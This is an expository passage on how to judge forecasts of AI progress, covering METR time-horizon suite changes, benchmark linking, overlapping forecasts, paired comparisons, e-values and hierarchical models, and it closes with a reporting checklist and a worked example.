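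FrontierMath has changed too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose Epoch AI had only dropped seven problems, and a model had solved 30 of the remaining 43 and none of the seven. The same model's score would rise from 60% to about 70%, and a forecast that it would pass 65% would go from wrong to right. The survey's very accurate FrontierMath forecast was for the uncorrected version.

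### Linking an old test to a new one

METR's time horizons show how a planned revision can affect a measurement. METR gives each model a set of tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the S-shaped curve from earlier sections, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of h therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite.

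METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) announced a suite of 228 tasks, up from 170. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A question asking whether any model released by the end of August 2025 would reach a three-hour horizon resolves "no" on the old suite and "yes" on the new one.

A tester needs models with scores on both versions to carry a forecasting record across such a change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, counts such models among 62 AI systems released up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 have publicly downloadable weights. Costa chose the systems partly for an earlier attempt to link computing power to capabilities, so the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field.

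Costa linked METR's two versions with a straight line,

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

If b is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor, and growth rates do not change. The estimate from seven systems is 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At 1.206, a model with twice another's horizon on the old suite has 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, so the same progress looks faster. Across the 95% interval, a forecast horizon of eight times the linked models' average on the old suite converts to anywhere from 8.4 to 18 times their average on the new one.

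The stretch also depends on very few models. Seven models in METR's January table have both values, and a line through them has a slope of 1.26. (The difference from Costa's figure may reflect later corrections to the data.) Without the two GPT-4 versions, the slope is 1.03, almost a pure shift. Costa got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275 by leaving out one system at a time, but that check cannot show the effect of leaving out two similar systems together.

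With seven shared systems, the link between METR's suites has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if the stretch is at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch would take 31 shared systems for this link and 23 for the link between the knowledge benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. METR says it re-estimated 14 models, twice as many as Costa used. By the same calculation, 14 would be enough to detect a stretch of about 15%.

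The slope of the MMLU link, which uses six systems, depends on the scale. It is 0.976 if Costa converts the scores to log-odds, 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* explains that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A forecaster who says that progress "doubled its pace" on such a benchmark has chosen a scale, and another reasonable scale might show no change.

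Scaling forecasts also have little data to be tested against, since only seven of the 62 systems have both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Developers have not disclosed enough to estimate that computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. None of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR horizon in the audit, though this partly reflects Costa's use of version 1.1. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists earlier measurements of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

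METR's programme supplies 52 of the audit's 71 substantive measurements (73.2%). Costa adds the squares of each source's share to get 0.542, and dividing 1 by that sum gives the equivalent of 1.85 equally large sources. METR's 52 measurements are exactly twice the number of systems with METR horizons (26), so the audit probably counts each model's 50% and 80% horizons separately, although METR calculates both from the same curve. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, but an error in METR's tasks or methods could still affect most of the results in the sample.

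### How the pace changed in METR's series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. It also said the trend might have sped up since 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, only six data points supported this at first. METR's January 2026 estimates are below, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

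| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first estimate for version 1.1 uses their original results.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in version 1.1. At 207 days per doubling, the best model 273 days later should have had a horizon of 60 × 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes. METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that day in November 2025. Growth from 60 to 320 minutes in 273 days is a doubling every 113 days.

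METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which excludes the forecast of 150. But the starting value was also uncertain, with an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. On the original suite, the same calculation starts from 56 minutes and predicts 140, which is within METR's interval of 110 to 1,268 for Opus 4.5. Whether the forecast falls inside METR's interval therefore depends on the version of the test.

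METR then found that an unintended penalty in its curve fitting had made the curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting this mistake in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes and the implied doubling time would be 130 days. That is still much shorter than 207 days, so the mistake does not explain the miss.

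### Why four models above the line are not four refutations

The table extends the 207-day trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to four later models. The last column starts from 106 minutes, the upper end of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, instead of 60. The measured horizons predate the March correction.

| Model (2025) | Projected | Measured, with 95% interval | Projected from 106 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
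| o3 (April) | 71 min | 121 min (74–201) | 126 min |
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | 80 min | 101 min (58–170) | 142 min |
| GPT-5 (August) | 104 min | 214 min (117–480) | 184 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 150 min | 320 min (170–729) | 264 min |

All four models beat the projection. If each had an independent even chance of doing so, all four would beat it one time in 16. But the four projections share a starting point, so the results aren't independent. If the true starting value was 106 minutes, o3 and Claude Opus 4 fell below the projection.

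A model that beats a trend line also raises the starting point for its successors. From GPT-5's 214 minutes, the old trend gives 308 minutes for Opus 4.5, and METR measured 320. So GPT-5 already had nearly all of Opus 4.5's lead over the original trend line in August. Opus 4.5's November result is evidence that progress did not fall back afterwards, but little evidence of a second surprise.

The models also took the same tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, every strong model's horizon is too high. When METR changed the suite, the horizons of all five 2025 models measured on both versions rose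 by 7% to 55%, while those of both GPT-4 versions decreased.

A single change can also speed up progress on several measures at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress clearly accelerated, apparently beginning with the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

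### The newest readings

Later results from version 1.1 are hard to use for judging forecasts. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at just under 12 hours. Succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes would have lowered the model's estimate to nine hours, because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have lowered the estimate to about seven hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

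In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she predicted the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was already about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole 15-to-40-hour range. Lee (2026) wrote in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the apparent acceleration could have been real or a statistical artifact.

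METR has since updated its tests again, and the results came out on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it makes the acceleration harder to dismiss as an artifact of a test that had become too easy. A work week of about 40 hours would fall at Cotra's 80th percentile, though on a different suite from the one she had in mind.

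Estimates of the pace are more robust than estimates of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time. Forecasts of the doubling time can therefore be judged more reliably than forecasts that a particular model will pass a 24-hour horizon.

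### Overlapping forecasts

Forecasters who look several years ahead often update their predictions every month, which produces many forecasts but few separate tests. For example, someone who makes a three-year forecast every month, from the start of a six-year period to its midpoint, will have 37 forecasts to check by the end. At most two of them cover periods that don't overlap.

If each month brings an independent surprise, the error in a three-year forecast is the sum of 36 surprises. Forecasts made a month apart share 35 of them, so their errors have a correlation of 35/36, or 0.97. For measuring average bias, the 37 forecasts give about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Averaging all 37 is therefore slightly less precise than averaging only the two that do not overlap, which are independent. The full average gives too much weight to the middle of the period, because 36 forecasts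 include the last month of the third year and only one includes the first month of the first. For measuring the spread of the errors, the 37 forecasts give as much information as 2.04 independent ones.

Financial economists have struggled with the same problem. In *Long-Horizon Predictability* (2019), Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson examined claims that share valuations predict stock returns many years ahead. They found that overlapping returns add only a little information, and that even after the usual statistical adjustments for overlap, the evidence looks much stronger than it is.

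Forecasts made on the same day for different horizons also overlap. If monthly surprises are independent, the errors of one-year and three-year forecasts have a correlation of 0.58, and the errors of two-year and three-year forecasts have a correlation of 0.82. Being right at all three horizons therefore counts as fewer than three independent tests.

### Does success at short horizons support long-range forecasts?

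Six years contain 72 separate one-month forecasts but only two separate three-year ones. There is a good argument for using short-range results to judge long-range forecasts, because a long forecast is a series of short ones and a short record shows how large the error in each tends to be. Suppose a forecaster's one-year errors in predicting the time horizon have a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the errors are independent from year to year, the five-year error has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5, or 1.1 doublings, which is a factor of about 2.2. The forecaster could then state a five-year interval without waiting five years to test one.

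METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, notes that the tasks behind the time-horizon trend differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Over that range, a twofold error at one end changes the estimated doubling time by only about 8%. METR also found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, although the horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

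Errors in forecasting the pace of progress are unlikely to be independent from one year to the next. If a forecaster underestimates growth by half a doubling every year, the five-year error is 2.5 doublings, a factor of 5.7. METR's series is some evidence of this, since the faster pace that began around 2024 had apparently not ended by late 2026. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, so it may still be right. A record of one or two rounds cannot show whether errors persist or cancel out.

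Two growth paths can also be almost identical for a year and then diverge. Suppose one forecaster expects the horizon to double every 120 days, and another expects the first doubling to take 120 days and each later one to take 10% less time than the last. After a year their predictions differ by a factor of 1.3, which is less than METR's usual measurement error. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and the second forecast becomes infinite after 1,200 days.

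Researchers disagree about whether growth in AI time horizons will stay exponential. The METR author thinks there is a good argument that general AI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter controls how quickly this happens. Changing it moves the forecast arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for choosing the right value. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's published data fit several growth paths. A coming slowdown would be just as hard to detect, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential.

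Long-range forecasts also tend to be about more than the tasks in the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

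Naam is right about the level, since the OpenAI figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below a work week. The growth rate is less clear. A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the four percentages, puts the horizon at a little under one hour in March, which would mean a doubling about every five months, but four numbers support only a rough estimate. Naam's claim that growth was much slower than forecast is also about tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, not 50%. Work that depends on judgement could lag further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

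Short-range results can discredit a long-range forecast more easily than they can confirm it. METR's original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. If the best model reached about 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would still reach 167 hours by late 2027 even if the doubling time returned to the old 207 days, and the 2030 forecast would be about two years too late. If progress had followed the old trend exactly, the horizon in September 2026 would have been about six hours. That would have been consistent with reaching 167 hours in 2030, but also with a slowdown in 2028 that delayed reaching 167 hours until 2040.

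## How can a short record be made to tell more?

Testers can't make evaluation rounds arrive sooner, but they can learn more from the few they have by comparing forecasters with each other, working out how the forecast errors should be correlated, or using tests that stay valid when someone checks the results early. Each method needs assumptions, and some test something narrower than calibration.

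### Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes

When two forecasters answer the same questions, a surprise that hurts one usually hurts the other too. The tester can subtract one forecaster's score from the other's and study the differences. Their variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

If two forecasters' scores on the same questions each have variance s² and a correlation of c, the difference between the scores has variance 2s²(1 − c). With c = 0.9, this variance is a tenth of what it would be if the forecasters had answered unrelated questions.

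Suppose A and B have these Brier scores in four rounds.

| Round | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

A's lead averages 0.035. Treating each round's difference as one observation gives a 95% interval of 0.014 to 0.056, so four rounds are enough to show that A is better. If A and B had earned the same scores on different questions, the interval would run from −0.06 to 0.13.

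How much of a shock cancels depends on how the two forecasts differ. If A predicts a score of a, B predicts b, the midpoint between them is m and the actual score is y, the difference between their squared errors is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = 2(b − a)(y − m).

Suppose B's forecast is 3 points higher than A's on every benchmark, and a new training method lifts every score to 5 points above the midpoint between their forecasts. B's squared error is then 30 lower than A's on every benchmark. It would be 30 higher if scores fell 5 points below the midpoint. But if B is 3 points higher on half the benchmarks and 3 points lower on the rest, the shock's effect cancels out in the average. Comparing forecasters on the same benchmarks therefore removes most of the shock when they disagree about particular benchmarks, but much less when one of them expects faster progress overall.

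According to Lai and colleagues, if two forecasters give probabilities p and q for a yes/no event whose true chance is π, the difference between their Brier scores has variance 4(p − q)²π(1 − π). Someone who correctly says 70% has an expected lead of only 0.01 over someone who says 60%, and a tester would need more than 500 independent events to have an 80% chance of detecting it. About 50 events are enough to distinguish someone who correctly says 80% from someone who says 50%.

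A paired comparison shows which forecaster is better, not whether either is calibrated. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 85% will beat one who always says 95%, although both are overconfident. Conversely, calibration tests don't show which of two methods performs better, because performance also depends on sharpness (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021, *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*). The second forecaster can be a simple rule, such as extending last year's trend, so testers can run a paired comparison even when only one person has made forecasts.

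### Panel tests

Economists have the same kind of data when forecasters predict growth in many countries every year. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) tests whether two sets of such forecasts are equally accurate. One of its tests averages the differences in squared error across countries within each block of time, then applies a t-test to the block averages. The comparison of A and B above used this calculation, which has the same strengths and limits as the earlier t-test with one average per round.

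Qu and colleagues also consider a test that reverses the signs of the block averages, as the wild cluster bootstrap does. But its p-value is the share of sign patterns whose total is further from zero than the observed total, so it is zero whenever all the averages have the same sign. When two forecasters are equally accurate, this happens 12.5% of the time with four rounds and 6.25% with five, and those are the false-alarm rates of a nominal 5% test.

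A tester can group the data by country instead of by time, which in AI forecasting would mean treating coding, mathematics and science benchmarks as separate observations. Tests that group data this way were tried in simulations where two sets of forecasts were equally accurate. They were meant to have a 5% false alarm rate, but when a single shock affected all the groups, they wrongly found a difference in accuracy 15% to 20% of the time with five groups and 27% to 29% with ten. The false alarm rate of the t-test on blocks of time stayed close to 5%.

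In simulations with at least 50 periods, a correction that removes the correlation between groups brought the false alarm rate back to about the right level. But the correction estimates the correlations from changes over time. With only four rounds and five groups, it can't be computed, because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse.

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) proposes rival tests that allow for common shocks, and reports that they perform very well in small samples. But in simulations by Qu and colleagues with 50 periods and moderately persistent errors, the rival test of overall accuracy gave false alarms about 10% of the time, and a version that tests each group separately did so 25% to 57% of the time. A method that needs more than 50 periods to become reliable is of little use for a record of AI forecasts.

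Qu and colleagues applied their own tests to 30 years of forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and by Consensus Economics, which surveys private forecasters. The IMF was significantly better at predicting the current year's inflation. For economic growth, they mostly found no significant difference, except in 2008, at the peak of the financial crisis, when the IMF did better. Two competent forecasters can therefore be hard to rank even after 30 years, and the difference between them may appear only in unusual years.

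### Testing a joint forecast

Forecasters who give a separate interval for each benchmark don't say whether they expect to be wrong about all of them at once. They can do so with a joint forecast, which gives a probability to every combination of results. The tester compares the first result with its forecast, then the second with its forecast given the first result, and so on. If the joint forecast is right, the resulting PIT values are independent and uniform even though the results are correlated.

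Suppose a forecaster claims that the standardised errors on two benchmarks are normal with a correlation of 0.8. If the first error is 2, the second should be around 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A second error of 1.8 would look like a large surprise if judged alone, but it is unremarkable given the first error, with a PIT of 0.63.

The same method can discredit a claimed correlation. If the errors are 1.2 and −1.2, both results lie inside the forecaster's 80% intervals. But given an error of 1.2 on the first benchmark, the forecast puts the chance of an error of −1.2 or lower on the second at about one in 6,000. The claim that the two benchmarks move together is therefore almost certainly wrong, though the separate forecasts may be fine.

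Testing forecasts for many benchmarks jointly still gives only one observation per round of the shock they share. Suppose a forecaster predicts 50 benchmarks and claims a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of errors. The errors in one round then contain 50 independent pieces of information, namely their average and 49 differences between benchmarks. A shock that moves every score equally changes the average but not the differences, so only the average would show if the real shocks were twice as large as claimed. Four rounds therefore provide 196 checks on the variation between benchmarks but only four on the size of the shocks. Even if those four averages had exactly the claimed spread, the true spread could be anywhere from 0.60 to 2.87 times the claimed spread, as in the earlier example with four outcomes.

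Diebold, Hahn and Tay (1998) developed methods for evaluating joint forecasts, including forecasts of correlations that change over time. They applied these methods to high-frequency exchange rates, which provide a new result every few minutes or less.

The order in which a tester takes the results can change how well the test works, and someone who tries several orders can report the most convenient one. *Multivariate Specification Tests Based on a Dynamic Rosenblatt Transform* (2018) uses simulations to examine the effect of the order. It also notes that the standard procedure needs continuous outcomes, so yes/no questions require a different one. Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, propose tests based on proper scoring rules instead. A score for the whole joint forecast does not depend on the order of the results.

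Surveys of AI forecasters could start with a simpler question, such as how many of 20 results will exceed the respondent's own medians. A calibrated forecaster expects ten. The count has a standard deviation of 2.2 if the errors are independent, but 4.8 if they are normal with a correlation of 0.3. Someone who gives a narrow range around ten and then sees 18 results above the medians has underestimated the shocks that affect many results at once.

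### Sequential tests and e-values

Most statistical tests assume that the tester chose the number of results in advance. Suppose someone instead checks a forecaster's 90% intervals after every result, using an exact one-sided 5% test each time, and stops at the first rejection. Even if the true coverage is 90%, the chance of a rejection within 20 independent results is about 9%, and it keeps rising as the record grows.

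E-values avoid this problem. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes an e-value as the result of a bet against a hypothesis. An e-value is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a forecaster's intervals have 90% coverage, and a tester bets that coverage is 60%. A hit is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 as likely under 60% coverage as under 90%, so it multiplies the evidence against 90% coverage by 2/3. A miss is 0.4/0.1 = 4 times as likely, so it multiplies that evidence by 4. If coverage is 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1, so the bet is fair.

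Suppose there is one result per round, and the first five are a hit, two misses, a hit and another miss. The evidence goes from 1 to 0.67, 2.67, 10.7, 7.1 and finally 28.4, which is above 20, so the tester can reject 90% coverage at the 5% level. The tester can check after every result because, as Arnold and colleagues explain, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the record becomes.

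Tracking the evidence as it accumulates can also reveal errors that later cancel out. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster whose bias changes direction halfway through the year. The PIT values for the whole year may look uniform, even though the evidence could have passed the threshold by summer. An AI forecaster who underestimates progress for two years and overestimates it for the next two would be a similar case. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses e-values in this way and treats a sustained rise as informative even when it stays below the threshold.

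The main weakness is that the tester has to choose what to bet on before seeing the result. If true coverage is 60%, the bet in the example reaches 20 after about ten results on average. If it is 80%, the evidence tends to shrink, because a bet on 60% makes money in the long run only when coverage is below about 77%. A bet on 80% would take nearly 70 results to reach 20. The tester could put half the money on each, but then the five results above would give 17.4, just short of 20. The tester could also estimate the forecaster's faults from earlier results and use them to choose the next bet.

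The multiplication in the example is valid because the results came from different rounds. Suppose instead that all five came from the same round and were always all hits or all misses. A forecaster with 90% coverage would then have a 10% chance of five misses, which would make the product 4⁵, or 1,024. The product's expected value would be over 100, when it should be at most 1.

Vovk and Wang show that e-values can always be averaged, however they depend on each other, and that no other method that treats them symmetrically does better in general. If the three misses and two hits came from one round, the average would be (3 × 4 + 2 × 2/3)/5, or 2.67, instead of the product, 28.4. The tester can then multiply the averages from successive rounds. A round's average is at most 4, when every interval misses, so two rounds can give at most 16 and the tester needs at least three to reach 20. If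 40% of the intervals miss in every round, each round's average is 2 and the tester needs five rounds.

With a joint forecast of the results in each round, the tester could multiply the returns on bets within a round as well as across rounds. Each bet would use the forecast's probability for that result given the earlier results in the round. A rejection would count against the joint forecast as a whole, including its claims about how the results are correlated.

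*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives similar rules for combining e-values and warns that simply multiplying them gives results that vary a lot. For results that arrive in sequence, it suggests defaulting to a method that adjusts the stakes based on earlier results.

Overlapping forecasts need a higher threshold. Suppose that each month someone forecasts a score 12 months ahead. The tester can divide the forecasts into 12 series, one for each calendar month, so that forecasts within a series do not overlap, then multiply the e-values within each series and average the 12 products. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a tester who wants to be free to stop at any time should multiply the usual threshold by e log(k), where e is 2.718 and k is the number of periods ahead. For k = 12, the threshold rises from 20 to 135.

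### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model divides each forecast error into parts. For a model from family f, tested on task i in round t, it might be

error = μ + rₜ + bᵢ + g_f + noise,

where μ is the forecaster's long-run bias, rₜ is the common shock in the round, bᵢ is the usual error on the task and g_f is the usual error for the model family. The method estimates all these parts together. A family with only two results gets an estimate close to the average for all families, which prevents the tester from reading too much into two results.

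Repeating benchmarks and model families across rounds helps a tester separate the sources of forecast error. If a benchmark appears in only one round, a large error on it could come from the benchmark itself or from an interaction with that round's new methods. If every model in a round belongs to a new family, the tester can't cleanly separate the effect of the round from the average effect of the new families.

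Repetition does not solve the shortage of rounds. With 50 tasks and dozens of families, the tester can estimate how much tasks and families vary. But the tester must estimate the spread of the round effects from only three or four shocks, so that estimate depends heavily on the prior, meaning what the tester assumed about the spread beforehand.

Suppose the long-run bias is zero, the shocks are normally distributed, and each round has enough tasks for the tester to measure its shock exactly. The shocks observed so far have a root mean square of 0.5 stated standard deviations. Two testers each use a standard prior that counts as four imaginary rounds. The shocks in those rounds have a standard deviation of 0.25 for one tester and 1 for the other. The table gives each tester's 90% interval for the shock in the next round.

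| Real rounds | Tester who expected small shocks | Tester who expected large shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.53 | ±2.13 |
| 3 | ±0.72 | ±1.56 |
| 4 | ±0.74 | ±1.47 |
| 10 | ±0.78 | ±1.20 |
| 40 | ±0.81 | ±0.95 |

After four rounds, one interval is still twice as wide as the other, although both are based on the same data. A prior with the weight of one imaginary round would bring them closer together, at ±0.93 and ±1.27. Testers can take a prior from longer records in other fields, such as elections or economic forecasting, but they must then assume that AI progress is about as surprising as events in those fields. At a minimum, they should report the results for several priors.

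### Collecting better data

Forecasters can get more results from a short record by making frequent short-range forecasts, provided each one covers a new period. Over four years, quarterly forecasts give 16 results per question, compared with four from annual forecasts. Weekly updates to a forecast of a year-end score add no outcomes, although they can show how quickly the forecaster responds to news.

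The 16 quarterly results may still provide less information than 16 independent ones, because a forecaster who keeps underestimating the pace of progress will make similar errors quarter after quarter. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 for neighbouring quarters and halves with each further quarter between them, 16 quarters measure average bias about as precisely as six independent rounds. A tester with only 16 results could easily miss a correlation of that size. Quarterly forecasts also test a different skill from predicting scores several years ahead.

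Forecasters should freeze their predictions before the results come out. Two of the surveys described earlier stayed open while important results appeared, so some respondents had information that others lacked. A frozen forecast also has to specify the test. Costa says a benchmark score depends on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting or agent software, the computing budget for answering, the grading method and the date. Changing the grader can change the score even when the answers stay the same. If a forecast leaves these details open, someone has to choose them after seeing the scores.

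Costa cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as an example of a more controlled design. The evaluation fixed the agent software and the number of tokens (pieces of text) models could use, included tasks developers had not seen, and reported costs alongside the results.

When a benchmark changes, its developers should test some of the same models on both versions. Costa recommends choosing these models deliberately, so that they cover the old range of scores and come from different families. Fewer models are needed when their scores are more widely spread. The earlier figure of 31 shared models for METR's two suites assumes the same spread of scores as in the current seven. If the spread were twice as wide and the noise stayed the same, about ten would be enough to detect the same 10% stretch.

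Using several independent test programmes can reduce the error that comes from how any one programme runs its tests. Suppose all of a programme's scores share this error, which has a standard deviation of 4 points. Adding tasks may never reduce it, but averaging four independent programmes would halve it. If the programmes test some of the same models, researchers can also estimate how much the programmes' methods differ. But four programmes that test the same models in the same year still capture only that year's surprises. Costa notes that the field lacks overlapping programmes that run for several years.

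### A reporting checklist and a worked example

A report on a forecasting record should:

- give the date of each forecast, the exact version of the test, and the rules for running and grading it;
- include every forecast whose deadline has passed, and list those that never resolved;
- state the number of rounds, the number of outcomes in each, and the rule for separating rounds, fixed in advance;
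- give the results for each round as well as the pooled result;
- compare the forecaster with a simple rule on the same outcomes;
- explain what the error bars assume about correlation, and show how the answer changes under other assumptions;
- say how often the tester checked the results and why the record ends where it does.

Suppose a forecaster predicts scores on 50 tasks in each of four annual rounds, giving a median and a 90% interval for each score. The tester also fixes in advance a set of forecasts that extend the previous year's trend. The errors below are in units of the forecaster's stated standard deviation, and positive values mean scores were higher than forecast.

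| Round | Hits out of 50 | Average error | Mean squared error | Mean squared error of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 34 | 1.3 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.92 |

A naive tester treats the 200 results as independent. The forecaster's 90% intervals contained 168 of the outcomes, or 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 89%. That range excludes 90%, so the tester concludes that the intervals cover too few outcomes.

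An interval calculated from one hit rate per round runs from 65% to beyond 100%, which is compatible with 90% coverage. The e-values are also compatible with 90% coverage. With the bet on 60% coverage, their averages for the four rounds are 0.87, 1.73, 0.93 and 1.27, and the product of these averages is 1.8, far below the threshold of 20. Half of the 32 misses came in the second round.

The average errors have a mean of 0.83, with a naive interval of 0.71 to 0.94 and a correct interval of 0.25 to 1.40. Both intervals exclude zero, so the forecaster has been underestimating progress, but the size of the bias is much less certain than the naive interval implies. The forecasts are therefore miscalibrated, even though the evidence of poor coverage is weak.

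The forecaster also beat the trend in every round, with a mean squared error that was 0.41 lower on average (interval 0.19 to 0.63). Without pairing by round, the large differences between rounds would have hidden this lead. But scores exceeded the forecasts on average in all four years, and the trend forecasts were lower still, so the trend could be more accurate in a year of slow progress.
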